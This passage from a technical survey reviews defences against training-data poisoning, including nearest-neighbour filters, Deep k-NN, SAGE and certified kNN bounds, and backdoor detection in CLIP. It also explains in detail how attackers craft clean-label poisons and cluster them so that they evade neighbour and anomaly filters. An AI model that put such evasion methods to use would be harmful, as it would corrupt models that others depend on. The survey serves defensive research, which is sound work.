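The first three columns of figures are averages over the seven datasets. The vote had lower rates of both kinds of error than either distance filter, and it didn't need trusted data. This fits the attack. The poisons all started from a false label and were meant to avoid extreme values, so they were more likely to be near samples with a different label than to be far from all other samples. Müller and colleagues claim that their defence improves on earlier false-positive and false-negative rates by at least 50%. It removed about half as many clean samples as the vote but missed slightly more poisons.

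Results varied widely around these averages. All three older filters caught every poison in one of the clothing datasets, while the distance filter missed 97% of the poisons in the spam data. Paudice and colleagues had apparently caught all of theirs using the same score on the same collection of emails. The two tests used different attacks and different features, and either difference could explain the gap. Paudice and colleagues recorded only whether each of 54 words or characters appeared, whereas the later test used all 57 original features, including three that may have much larger values than the rest.

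The percentile threshold also did not reliably limit how many clean samples were removed. Müller and colleagues set the distance filter's threshold at the 99th percentile, which should have removed about 1% of the clean samples, but it removed 14% of them on a set of three handwritten digits.

Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, reversed the usual distance rule and removed samples that were unusually close to their neighbours. The attack they studied blends real samples of one class into poisons with another class's label. These poisons cluster near the first class's average, so an ordinary distance filter would have kept them. Their filter averages the distance from each sample to the nearest 10% of the dataset and flags low values. It found every poison without removing any clean samples on both handwritten digits and small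 photographs. But the reversed rule is specific to this attack, and on the machine data it would flag the legitimate idling readings first.

The plain k-th-neighbour distance did well against backdoors in CLIP, a method for training a model to match images with captions. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, note that poisoning 0.01% of the training data can be enough to plant such a backdoor. The images have captions instead of class labels, so a filter cannot take a vote among the neighbours' labels. Huang and colleagues found that the poisoned images had much sparser surroundings than clean ones, and that the k-th-neighbour distance could outperform detectors designed for backdoors.

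A simplified local outlier factor did even better. It leaves out the reachability distances and averages the ratio D(x)/D(z) over the k neighbours. In the machine example, the poison would score 5.25 and no honest reading would score more than 2. Huang and colleagues could clean a web dataset of millions of captioned images in 15 minutes on four graphics processors. They measured distances between the model's internal representations of the images rather than between the pixels.

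## Clean-label poisons and the choice of feature space

A filter that compares raw data has little evidence of a clean-label poison, because the attacker alters the poison's features only slightly. In the best-studied attacks on images, the attacker may change each colour value by no more than 8 or 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A photograph from CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If the attacker changes all of them by 8, the Euclidean distance between the altered image and the original is 8 × √3,072, or about 443. Two unrelated photographs whose values typically differ by 60 are about 3,300 apart, more than seven times as far.

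A network's activations can magnify the same change. Suppose a single unit multiplies each of the 3,072 values by +1 or −1 and adds up the results. If each value moves 8 steps up or down at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the sum typically shifts by about 443. An attacker who knows the signs can move every value in the direction that raises the sum, which then shifts by 8 × 3,072, or 24,576. Real networks have many layers of more complicated units, but many tiny changes can still add up to a large one if they are all matched to the weights.

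### Why distances lose contrast

A second drawback of raw data is that samples with many coordinates tend to be about equally far apart. Suppose each of m coordinates is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For two random samples, the squared difference in one coordinate averages 1/6, so the distance between them is close to √(m/6). This distance grows with m, but its standard deviation stays at about 0.24.

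| Coordinates | Typical distance | Standard deviation as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.52 | 48% |
| 100 | 4.1 | 6% |
| 784 | 11.4 | 2% |
| 3,072 | 22.6 | 1% |

With two coordinates and 1,000 other samples, a sample's nearest neighbour is typically about 0.02 away and the farthest sample about 1. With 3,072 coordinates, the nearest is about 21.9 away and the farthest 23.4, only 7% farther, so chance largely determines which samples count as neighbours. An attacker who moved one coordinate across its entire range would change the distance to another sample by at most about 0.02, a tenth of the ordinary variation in distance.

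Real measurements are less extreme because their coordinates depend on one another. Adjacent pixels tend to be similar, as do successive accelerometer readings, so the data vary in far fewer independent ways than the number of coordinates suggests. Even so, most of the variation may have nothing to do with the class. Two photographs of frogs can be far apart in pixel space because one has a dark background.

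The usual remedy is to measure distances between activations in the last layer before a network's output, where training has brought images of the same class together and moved different classes apart. This layer can still have many coordinates (2,048 in InceptionV3, a widely used image network), but they reflect the differences that matter for classification.

### Correct labels in the wrong place

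Shafahi and colleagues built poisons that work by feature collision. The attacker chooses a target, such as a photograph of an airplane that they want the model to mistake for a frog. The poison is a photograph of a frog, altered slightly so that its activations almost match the airplane's. A person would still label it "frog", but in feature space it lies among the airplanes.

When the defender trains the final layer, the boundary has to shift to put the poison on the frog side, and the nearby target ends up there too. In a test with photographs of dogs and fish, a single poison image rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average, while accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points.

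Feature collision depends on the attacker knowing the network, because another network might place the same poison elsewhere in feature space. Zhu introduced the convex-polytope attack, which surrounds the target with several poisons instead of placing one very close to it. A linear classifier's score at any point between the poisons is a weighted average of its scores at the poisons, so if it classifies all of them as frogs, it must also classify the target as a frog. The target therefore doesn't have to match any one poison closely, so the attack can tolerate some differences between networks.

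In both attacks, the poisoned image looks correctly labelled, but its position in feature space does not match its label. The first premise, that a harmful poison differs from clean data with the same label, therefore holds for these attacks if the filter uses suitable activations.

### The Deep k-NN filter

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proposed a filter based on this mismatch. The filter runs every training sample through a trained network and records the activations in the last layer before the output. It then applies Wilson's editing rule to these activations, removing each sample whose label is not the most common among its k nearest neighbours. Wilson broke ties at random, but Deep k-NN keeps any sample whose label ties for most common. The neighbours are drawn from the suspect training set itself, so they can include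 poisoned samples, whose labels are counted too.

The right k depends on the number of poisons. Suppose an attacker places n poisons close together among clean samples of the target's class. As with the rare fault readings, each poison can get at most n − 1 votes from its own group. The filter removes it if n − 1 is less than half of k, which means k > 2(n − 1).

Peri and colleagues give the slightly stricter rule k > 2n. With five poisons and k = 10, a poison has at most four neighbours with its own label and at least six with the other, so the filter removes it. The stricter rule would require k = 11, which helps if a clean frog lies among the airplanes. At k = 10, one such frog can tie the vote at five each, and the filter then keeps the poison. At k = 11, the vote is six to five against the poison, so the filter still removes it.

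The derivation also assumes that the clean neighbours share one label. If six clean neighbours were split evenly between airplanes and birds, four poisons would have the most common label and stay in the training set. Peri and colleagues did not see this in their experiments, where neighbourhoods usually contained only the target's class and the poisons' class.

### The original results

Peri and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10. For the feature-collision attack, they used 16 sets of 50 poisons and set k to 5,000, the number of images in each class. The filter removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images. For the convex-polytope attack, they used 102 sets of five poisons, each mixed into 500 images used to adapt a pretrained network to its task. With k = 50, the filter removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images, or about 21 clean images per set. None of the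 attacks succeeded after filtering.

Removing the samples farthest from their class average worked almost as well against the convex-polytope attack, finding 509 of the 510 poisons, but it discarded 9.1% of the clean images. Against feature collision it found only 395 of the 800 poisons. Its quota there was 1% of each class, or roughly 50 of about 5,000 images, so it could have caught all 50 poisons in a set only if nearly every one were farther from the class average than every clean image.

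These tests counted only sets of poisons that had succeeded without a defence. That is reasonable for testing whether a filter stops successful attacks, but the removal counts therefore exclude poisons that never got close enough to the target to have an effect, and these may be harder to detect.

More important, the activations came from networks trained only on clean images. Shafahi and colleagues had earlier retrained a whole network with one poison in the data. Its early layers adapted to the poison, whose activations moved back among those of its labelled class. The target's activations stayed where they were, so the attack failed, but a neighbour vote in the retrained network would not have flagged the poison. The label-flipping backdoor that Dey and Islam studied had the same effect on activations, although that attack succeeded.

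Deep k-NN therefore needs trustworthy activations, even though it needs no trusted reference data. In the convex-polytope test, the activations came from a network trained on 48,000 clean images, while the set to be filtered had 500. A public pretrained network could serve a similar purpose if the attacker had no influence on its training, but there may be no such network for a less common kind of sensor.

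### Choosing k and handling rare classes

Because a defender does not know how many poisons there are, Peri and colleagues advise setting k to between one and two times the size of the largest class. In their tests with five poisons and 50 images per class, the filter's success began to level off at about k = 10, twice the number of poisons, as predicted. The attack failed on every network once k exceeded 50. If k is more than twice the class size, a clean sample's neighbourhood extends into other classes, and the filter starts to remove good data. Test accuracy fell slightly once k passed that level and sharply once it passed four times the class size.

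This advice assumes classes of similar size. Suppose the target's class has only 20 frogs, every other class has 50 images, and k is 100. A poison labelled "ship" can then have all 20 frogs, the four other poisons and 76 images from other classes as its neighbours. If ships are the next closest class, the 45 clean ships and four poisons outnumber the frogs 49 to 20, so the filter keeps the poison.

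Peri and colleagues tested this by reducing the number of frog images while leaving the other classes at 50 images and k at 100. The defence became less successful with fewer than about 35 frog images. They then copied the images in the smaller class until it matched the others in size, which made the defence almost perfectly successful at every class size they tested. Copying also improved the trained model's accuracy, by 8% for the smallest classes.

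Copying samples might also protect rare machine faults, since copies of a genuine fault reading would vote for one another. But the experiment made the target's class scarce, not the class whose label the poisons carried. If the attacker poisons the scarce class, copying that class's samples also copies the poisons.

Peri and colleagues acknowledge that the filter relies on these two attacks clustering poisons in feature space, and that it may work less well without such clusters. They present the filter as a baseline for testing more sophisticated attacks.

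### Bullseye Polytope

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) improved on the convex-polytope attack in *Bullseye Polytope*. They found that the earlier attack often left the target near the edge of the region between the poisons, where a small difference between two networks could put it outside. Their attack places the target close to the centre. It also takes about seven minutes to make ten poisons instead of ten hours, so an attacker can more easily use more of them.

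The tests of Deep k-NN used 500 images for adapting the model, 50 targets and eight networks. The attacker did not know about the filter. The table gives averages for Bullseye Polytope.

| k | Poisons removed (of 5) | Attack success, 5 poisons | Poisons removed (of 10) | Attack success, 10 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 42.5% | – | 57.8% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 20.5% | 4.3 | 49.3% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 14.8% | 3.9 | 46.8% |
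| 8 | 4.8 | 1.3% | 5.7 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0% | 6.5 | 26.5% |
| 16 | 5.0 | 0% | 8.9 | 8.0% |
| 22 | 5.0 | 0% | 9.9 | 0.3% |

The results closely followed the rule for k. The filter stopped five poisons at k = 10 and ten poisons at about k = 22, and removed around 21 clean images in both cases. Bullseye Polytope did better than the older convex-polytope attack only when k was too small. At k = 1 with five poisons, it succeeded 20.5% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the older attack. Using k = 50, as Peri and colleagues advised, would have stopped both.

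If the poisons outnumber the clean samples of the target's class, the rule fails and most of the poisons pass the vote. The rule also assumes that the target belongs to one of the model's classes. In another test, Aghakhani and colleagues used photographs of flowers as targets, which the model had no class for. The poisons then gathered in a part of feature space that belonged to no class, where no single group of clean neighbours could outvote them. At k = 50 the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping it completely required setting k above 150 and removing more than 70 of the 500-odd samples, 45 of them clean.

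### The 2026 test with 500 poisons

Han and colleagues found that Deep k-NN, which they used as a baseline for their own filter, SAGE, missed most of the poisons. They inserted 500 poisons into CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and set k to 5,000, the number of images in each class. They tested feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching (an attack that does not rely on proximity to the target), each with three limits on how much each colour value could change. They ran 20 trials of each combination, with different targets, and the removal counts are averages.

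| Attack | Largest colour change | Success without a filter | Success with Deep k-NN | Poisons removed (of 500) | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 8 | 15% | 0% | 34 | 187 |
| Feature collision | 16 | 25% | 10% | 85 | 188 |
| Feature collision | 22 | 35% | 10% | 115 | 188 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 8 | 100% | 20% | 65 | 187 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 16 | 100% | 0% | 176 | 188 |
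| Bullseye Polytope | 22 | 95% | 10% | 219 | 187 |
| Gradient matching | 8 | 75% | 10% | 19 | 186 |
| Gradient matching | 16 | 95% | 10% | 39 | 186 |
| Gradient matching | 22 | 100% | 5% | 56 | 186 |

The filter removed between 4% and 44% of the poisons, yet the attacks succeeded in at most 20% of the trials. In every setting, the filter also discarded about 187 (0.4%) of the clean images, which suggests that the same unusual photographs fail the vote whatever the attacker does. Between 46% and 91% of all removed images were clean.

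With only 20 trials, small differences in success rate could easily be due to chance. An attack that works 14% of the time would still fail all 20 trials about 5% of the time, so a result of 0% is compatible with a real success rate of 14%. Feature collision at the smallest change fell from three successes to none, which is weak evidence for the filter. The other two attacks fell from at least 15 successes to at most four, and chance is not a plausible explanation for drops that large.

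Han and colleagues also ran Bullseye Polytope on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes. On average, Deep k-NN removed 78 of the 250 poisons, along with 143 clean images. The attack succeeded in 30% of trials without the filter and 20% with it, a difference of two trials.

### Why the results differ

The number of poisons does not explain why the filter found so few, because k was 5,000, well above twice the 500 poisons. If the activations had placed the poisons inside the target's class, around 4,500 clean neighbours would have outvoted at most 499 poisons. Most of the poisons that survived must therefore have had a different kind of neighbourhood in the activations the filter used.

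One possible reason is the source of those activations. Peri and colleagues used networks trained on clean data, but Han and colleagues do not state which network supplied the activations for Deep k-NN. If that network was trained on the poisoned data, the poisons could have moved back towards their labelled class, as in Shafahi and colleagues' retraining experiment.

The size of the alterations probably matters too. For both feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, the filter found more than three times as many poisons at the largest colour change as at the smallest. Deep k-NN removed almost all the poisons made by Aghakhani and colleagues, who allowed changes of 10% of the full range, or about 25 steps. Peri and colleagues' feature-collision poisons also contained a faint copy of the target image. A larger change lets the attacker move a poison deeper into the target's class, which makes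 the vote against it clearer.

The selection of poisons may explain part of the gap for feature collision. Han and colleagues counted every set, including those that would have failed without a filter, as at least 65% of the feature-collision attacks did. Selection cannot be the main explanation for Bullseye Polytope, which almost always succeeded.

The fall in attack success needs explaining, because hundreds of poisons remained in the training data. The filter may have removed the most effective ones. For feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, the poisons deepest in the target's class should be both the easiest for the vote to detect and the most useful to the attacker. An attack may also need a minimum number of poisons to work. Neither explanation fits gradient matching well. Its success fell from 75% to 10% when the filter removed 19 of 500 poisons, but in the original tests of the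 attack, it usually survived the random loss of half the training data.

Judging by the accuracy figures, something other than filtering may have contributed to the results. In the first gradient-matching setting, accuracy on ordinary images was 94.9% without a defence and 89.7% with Deep k-NN, although the filter had removed only 0.4% of the training images, far too few to explain a drop of five percentage points. Models trained from scratch after the other defences reached about 88% to 91%, even though those defences removed from under 900 to over 20,000 images. If the defended models were trained by a different procedure from the undefended ones, this could have lowered both their accuracy and the success of the attack. Han and colleagues did not test removing the same number of images at random, which would have settled the question.

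Deep k-NN can miss most clean-label poisons at the recommended setting, as the low removal counts directly show. It may still protect a model, at least when the defender trains the whole network from scratch, but the low attack success rates are weaker evidence for this.

### Poisons that fit in with their neighbours

Gradient matching is hard for any neighbour filter to detect because its poisons do not have to be near the target. During training, each sample pushes the network's weights in a direction, related to the gradient of the sample's error, that would improve the prediction for that sample. If the attacker could add the target airplane with the label "frog", that sample would push the weights towards the intended mistake. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) showed that slightly altered photographs of frogs can together push the weights in nearly the same direction.

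Only the poisons' combined gradient has to match the gradient that would train the model to misclassify the target, so no single poison needs activations like the target's. The attack also accounts for the weights in every layer, whereas feature collision uses only the last layer's activations. Geiping and colleagues plotted the poisons' activations and found them spread out like those of clean images in the same class. The nearest neighbours of a poison labelled "frog" can therefore be clean frog images with the same label.

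Geiping and colleagues' attack is particularly relevant to defenders who train a network from scratch. In that setting, it succeeded 90% of the time on an 18-layer network, compared with 3.8% when they used Bullseye Polytope's objective instead and 1.3% with feature collision. The poisons that Deep k-NN was designed to detect therefore work poorly when the network can adapt to them, and those that still work don't need to be detectable by their position in feature space.

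Geiping and colleagues also tried an outlier filter on a class of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, 2,000 of them poisons. Of the 500 images it removed, 248 were poisons, compared with the 200 expected from random removal. They do not identify this filter as Deep k-NN, so we can infer little from this result about label votes in particular. Han and colleagues provide some of that evidence. In their test, Deep k-NN removed 19 to 56 of 500 gradient-matching poisons, or at most 11%, while removing the same number of images at random would have caught only two or three.

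Nearest-neighbour filtering can also miss a clean-label backdoor, in which the attacker adds a trigger only to samples that already belong to the class they want the model to predict later. In a machine-monitoring system, the trigger could be a faint ripple added to readings that really are normal. The altered readings can stay close to other normal readings in feature space, in which case the neighbours' vote confirms their label. The model may still learn to associate the ripple with "normal", and then classify a faulty machine's reading as normal when it contains the ripple.

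Whether a vote catches such samples depends on how far the trigger moves their activations. The vote can find the samples if their activations move into another class's region, and a distance filter might find them if the activations move into a sparse region. Han and colleagues tested four clean-label backdoors but did not include Deep k-NN in that comparison.

### Comparing samples with known poisons

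SAGE replaces the vote on class labels with a comparison to a few samples that an expert has checked. In the standard version for CIFAR-10, the trusted set contains 22 images from the poisoned training set: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. The filter checks which of these images a new sample resembles, so it can detect a poison even if the poison's neighbours share its label.

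SAGE measures resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Each checked image with similarity s receives the weight

w = exp(τ · s),

where τ controls how much more the closest images count than the rest. The poison score is the total weight of the confirmed poisons divided by the total weight of all 22 images. SAGE removes a sample if its score is at least 0.5.

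Because there are ten times as many clean images as poisons, a sample must resemble the poisons considerably more. If its similarity is a to both poisons and b to all the clean images, the score reaches 0.5 when

τ(a − b) ≥ ln 10 ≈ 2.3.

The two similarities must differ by at least 0.18 when τ = 13 and by at least 0.65 when τ = 3.5. Han and colleagues report both values of τ for what appears to be the same configuration, so it is unclear how selective the tested filter was.

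The activations come from a network that Han and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, a separate collection of photographs, to place images of the same class near each other. They did not adjust the network to the data under attack, so it could not learn to adapt to the poisons.

On CIFAR-10, SAGE removed an average of 480 to 500 of the 500 poisons, depending on the setting. After filtering, feature collision and Bullseye Polytope never succeeded, and gradient matching succeeded in at most one of 20 trials. The filter removed between 769 and 995 images in total, or 1.5% to 2.0% of the training set. Between 35% and 51% of these were clean, or roughly 270 to 510 images, compared with about 187 for Deep k-NN. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE detected only 126 of 250 poisons and reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

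SAGE did less well against the four backdoors, which poisoned 10% of the images in one class. Without a defence, the trigger worked on 90% to 94% of test images from other classes. After SAGE, it still worked on 13% for one attack and 27%, 34% and 46% for the other three. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.4 percentage points for the first attack and by no more than half a point for the others. One competing defence, FLARE, reduced the trigger's success rate to between 5% and 10%, but accuracy dropped to between 46% and 55%.

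Training the network took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and checking 50,000 images took four minutes. The expert's work takes longer. Han and colleagues cite a test in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons with altered features and correct labels. If 1% of the images are poisons and an inspector recognises 14% of those, finding two would take an average of about 1,430 inspections. Forensic analysis after a known attack might find them faster, but a defender who has never noticed an attack has no examples to start from.

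Another risk is that the trusted set itself contains poisons. At the same detection rate, 20 randomly chosen images that pass inspection have about a 16% chance of including at least one. Han and colleagues did not test how such an error would affect SAGE. They did find that the filter removed around 200 clean images when given two clean examples from every class, but between 1,500 and 2,200 when the examples were chosen at random without regard to class.

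SAGE also depends on activations that suit the data. CIFAR-100 and both test collections consist of ordinary photographs. Han and colleagues expect that performance may decline on medical images and say other kinds of data would need a separate evaluation. Those would include vibration or movement readings.

An attacker who knows the method could make the poisons less similar to the confirmed ones or more similar to clean images. Han and colleagues argue that this is difficult without access to the network's weights, and that even an attacker with access would not know which samples the expert will check. A more serious possibility is that the attacker makes the poisons differ from one another, so that two confirmed examples would help little in finding the rest. Han and colleagues expect this variety to make each poison less effective, but they did not test this attack or any other designed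 to evade SAGE.

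## Groups of poisons that act as one another's neighbours

Against SAGE, an attacker might do best by making the poisons differ from one another. If a filter looks for neighbours in the suspect data itself, the attacker may do better by making them alike, because the poisons are then one another's neighbours. The third premise (that most of a sample's neighbours are clean) fails near such a group, even if poisons are rare in the whole dataset.

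A distance filter with k = 5 scores each sample by the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. If six poisons sit at the same point, each has five neighbours at distance zero, so all six score zero however far away the clean samples are. With only five poisons, each one's fifth neighbour is a clean sample, so its score is the distance to that sample. The attacker therefore needs k + 1 poisons in a group, or k if the search counts every sample as its own nearest neighbour. The poisons can also be slightly apart. If no two of the six are more than 0.01 apart, none can score above 0.01.

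An attacker needs fewer poisons to beat a label vote with the same k. The table assumes that the poisons share a label and are far from all clean data, and that the nearest clean samples have the other label.

| Poisons in the group | Fifth neighbour | Distance filter | Votes for the poison's label | Label vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Clean, far away | Removes them | 2 of 5 | Removes them |
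| 4 | Clean, far away | Removes them | 3 of 5 | Keeps them |
| 5 | Clean, far away | Removes them | 4 of 5 | Keeps them |
| 6 | Poison, at distance zero | Keeps them | 5 of 5 | Keeps them |

If the nearest clean samples have the same label as the poisons, the vote keeps even a single poison. A tight group of k + 1 poisons with the same label passes both filters, so combining the filters doesn't help. The local outlier factor also fails, because it compares each poison's density with that of the other poisons.

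In the toy data on standing and walking, a distance filter with k = 3 caught a single recording at 9.0 labelled "walking". If the attacker sends four such recordings, each scores zero, while the honest recordings score between 0.7 and 1.1. A filter that removes the highest-scoring recordings would remove the honest walk at 1.4 first. With all four poisons in the training set, the classifier's boundary moves from 0.7 to about 2.9, and it labels every honest walk as standing.

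### An attack designed to pass five filters

Koh and colleagues tested this weakness on real data by attacking a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a flat boundary with a wide gap on either side. The defender had the k-th-neighbour filter with k = 5 and the four other anomaly filters described earlier (class centroid, slab, training loss and low-rank subspace), and removed the 5% of each class with the highest scores before training.

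The attacker could add poisons equal to at most 3% of the clean data, with any features and labels valid for the dataset. The attacker also knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. The defender used one filter at a time, but the attacker had to prepare for all five. The researchers judged each attack by its result against the filter that limited the damage most.

Their most damaging attack raised the test error from 2.9% to 23.7% on Enron, a set of emails labelled as spam or legitimate, and from 11.9% to 29.2% on IMDB, a set of film reviews. Another attack raised the errors to 22.5% and 27.8%, and took only 27 seconds on two processor cores to reach 17% on Enron. A third, slower attack raised the error on Enron to 13% with only 1% poisons.

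Koh and colleagues plotted the error for the nearest-neighbour filter alone but did not give a number. The figures above are the lowest across the five filters, so the error with the neighbour filter was at least 23.7% on Enron and 29.2% on IMDB. They also found that the slower attack would have been just as effective if the neighbour filter had not been among the five. Yet the filter can still remove many clean emails. With 124 poisons among 4,261 emails, a quota of 5% removes about 213 emails, and nearly all of those are clean if the poisons score low.

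The centroid filter mattered much more because it limited how far from clean data the attacker could put the poisons. Without such a limit, an attacker can change a linear model almost arbitrarily. An attacker facing only the neighbour filter could have placed the groups much farther out, so the errors on Enron and IMDB are probably lower than those a defender using that filter alone would risk.

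The same attacks did less damage to image data. Adding 3% poison raised the error from 1% to 8% on photographs of dogs and fish but had little effect on handwritten 1s and 7s. This fits earlier calculations by Steinhardt and colleagues, which showed that the centroid and slab filters protect the digits well against small amounts of poison.

### How earlier attacks fared

None of the existing attacks Koh and colleagues tried got past the filters. One common type adjusts each poison separately to increase the model's error. Even after the researchers modified it to stay within the centroid and slab filters' limits, it could not raise the error on Enron above 10%. One reason was that the poisons started in different places and often ended up far apart, where an anomaly filter could find them. A label-flipping attack at the 3% level raised the error by only two percentage points, although it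 faced just the centroid filter.

A defender who had tested only against those older attacks would have thought the filters fairly safe. In the earlier experiments, too, the filters succeeded mostly against attackers who had not planned for them.

The attacker in this study had unusually good information, but could beat the neighbour filter without knowing exactly how the defender trained the model. When Koh and colleagues changed the defender's training method or the measure of error that training minimised, the attacks remained effective against every filter except the one based on training loss. Koh and colleagues leave open whether the attacks would work against neural networks. A person might also notice the poisons, because a harmful combination of word counts may not match any sentence that someone would write.

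### Why a tight group can be as harmful as a scattered one

Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker targeting a linear support vector machine can put all the poisons in a few places without losing power.

During training, a poison that the model classifies correctly and outside the margin has no effect on the boundary. Any other poison changes the model's weights in proportion to its coordinates, so for these poisons, if they have the same label, only the sum of the coordinates matters. Suppose three such poisons with one label are at (1, 0), (2, 3) and (3, 0). Their coordinates add up to (6, 3). Three copies at the average position, (2, 1), have the same sum and therefore produce the same classifier.

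The copies must also get past the filter. They do if the region of permitted samples is convex, because the average of points in a convex region is also in that region. A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The centroid, slab, loss and low-rank filters all have convex regions for each class. The neighbour filter doesn't, but it passes the copies because they are so close together.

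By the theorem, an attacker who can produce a given two-class model with some number of poisons can produce the same model with at most that many poisons placed at just two points, one for each class. The proof also covers logistic regression, another common linear classifier. It treats the permitted region as fixed, although a real filter's region shifts a little when the poisons change. It also allows fractional numbers of copies.

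With ten classes, poisons placed at 90 points are enough to attack a support vector machine. The full MNIST set of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images, so 3% is 1,800 poisons, an average of 20 at each point. That is well above the six needed to defeat a distance filter with k = 5. In a test on the ten digits, one attack raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7% against the loss filter and to 15.2% against the centroid filter.

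### Raising k or looking for excessive density

Deleting repeated samples would not reliably remove poisons concentrated in a few places. Koh and colleagues point out that small random differences between the poisons would defeat this defence while keeping the group tight. Deletion could also distort honest sensor data. If an idling machine reports hundreds of readings of 1.2, deleting the repeats would remove evidence that idling is common.

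A higher k is more promising, but it has to be at least as large as the largest group the attacker can form. Suppose 30 of 1,000 machine readings are poisons, all at one point far from the clean data. With k = 30, each poison's thirtieth neighbour is clean and therefore far away, so a distance filter can find the whole group.

Suppose the clean readings include 20 from a real fault, which also lie far from normal operation. Each has only 19 others like it, so its thirtieth neighbour is a distant reading of another kind, and the filter flags all 20. Any k large enough to flag isolated groups of up to 30 poisons also flags isolated groups of up to 30 clean readings. If the filter searches only among readings with the same label, the fault readings have no thirtieth neighbour.

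A label vote would need an even higher k. The Deep k-NN rule requires k = 59 to outvote 30 poisons surrounded by samples with another label. At that k, the vote would also remove every isolated fault with 30 readings or fewer.

Another option is a density rule that flags samples whose neighbours are unusually close, but legitimate sensor readings are often that close too. Suppose a machine idles for eight hours and its sensor, which rounds to one decimal place, reports once a minute. If the 480 readings are evenly divided between 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, each value occurs 160 times. With k = 5, every reading scores zero, just as six coincident poisons would, so the density rule would delete all 480. Exempting exact repeats would keep these readings but also let coincident poisons through.

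An attacker who knew about the density rule could spread the group out until its spacing looked normal. For a linear model, this should weaken the attack only slightly, as long as the poisons' average position stays the same, each one still affects the boundary and all stay inside the permitted region. None of the five filters that Koh and colleagues tested penalised density, so their experiments don't show how much protection such a rule would add. They doubt that better anomaly detectors alone would be enough, because for many ordinary distributions even a perfect model of clean data cannot stop an attacker from substantially skewing the statistics.

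Searching for neighbours only in a trusted set prevents poisons from counting as one another's neighbours. But Koh and colleagues warn that such a set is particularly vulnerable to clean-label poisons that get past the people who check it.

### Density as evidence against Beta Poisoning

In August 2025, Gulciftci and Gursoy showed that density can be very useful for detecting poisons when the attacker doesn't expect a defender to use it. Beta Poisoning blends samples from one class and labels the blends as another class, favouring blends that look most typical of the first class. The poisons therefore end up near that class's average and close to one another.

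Gulciftci and Gursoy's rule for flagging samples with unusually close neighbours gave its perfect results with a distance threshold between 3 and 5. It missed poisons at lower thresholds and flagged clean images at higher ones. They expect the rule to have more difficulty where clean samples are denser, as in the example of the idling machine.

A second neighbour-based rule finds the most common label among a set number of each sample's nearest neighbours, then among twice that number, and flags the sample if the two labels differ. The rule assumes that a poison's closest neighbours are other poisons with the same false label, while those slightly farther away are clean samples of the class it has been placed among.

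Comparing the majority labels in two neighbourhood sizes detects groups of poisons only within a certain range of sizes. Suppose the rule compares a sample's 10 nearest neighbours with its 20 nearest, and all the surrounding clean samples share one label. In a group of 8, each poison has 7 others nearby, which are a majority of its 10 neighbours but a minority of its 20, so the rule flags it. In a group of 5, the 4 others are a minority in both neighbourhoods, and in a group of 15, the 14 others are enough for a majority in both. Only groups of 7 to 10 produce a clear change of majority. An attacker who knew the neighbourhood sizes could avoid that range.

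The other two rules use a class average instead of neighbours. They measure the distance from each sample with the poisons' label to the average of the class that the poisons imitate. One rule flags samples whose distance is below a threshold. The other groups the distances into clusters and flags the samples in the closest cluster, so it would flag some samples even in a clean dataset. Both require knowing which class the poisons imitate.

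Gulciftci and Gursoy tested the rules on two classes at a time, using handwritten 4s and 6s from MNIST and photographs of airplanes and ships from CIFAR-10. They set the poisoning rate at 20% and averaged the results of five runs. They also ran a preliminary test on CIFAR-100. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of poisons the rule found, and the second is the share of flagged samples that were poisons.

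| Rule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually close neighbours | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Small and doubled neighbourhoods | 100% / 55% | 98% / 62% | 95% / 39% |
| Closest cluster to the class average | 100% / 100% | 100% / 95% | 98% / 100% |
| Threshold on distance to the class average | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 98% / 98% |

The doubled-neighbourhood rule found almost all the poisons but also flagged many clean images. The accuracy figures imply that it flagged about 20% of the clean images in MNIST, 12% in CIFAR-10 and 29% in CIFAR-100. Gulciftci and Gursoy attribute these false positives mainly to clean samples near the class boundary, where the most common label can easily change as the neighbourhood grows.

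These results are close to a best case for the defender. The researchers chose each rule's settings to give the highest accuracy, which requires knowing which samples are poisons. They ran the attack in its original form with default settings and did not test attacks designed to evade the rules, which they left for future work. In the study by Koh and colleagues, the attacker instead adapted to fixed filters. In both studies, the side that could adapt to the other did very well, so neither shows what happens when both can adapt.

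### What a certified bound guarantees

In *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved a certified bound for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new input by a vote among its k nearest training samples. The bound limits what any attacker can achieve with a given number of poisons, however the attacker coordinates them.

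Let the winning label a have s votes and the runner-up b have t. If the attacker inserts a poison close to the input, it enters the neighbourhood and pushes out the farthest of the existing neighbours. In the worst case, the attacker removes a vote for a and adds one for b, which reduces the margin by two. After e insertions, the margin is still at least

s − t − 2e.

The prediction cannot change if s − t is greater than 2e. For example, with k = 15, a vote of twelve to three gives a margin of nine. Four poisons can reduce it to one, and a fifth can reverse the result. The same limit applies if the attacker alters or deletes training samples. If the classifier breaks ties in favour of a, a margin of exactly 2e is also enough.

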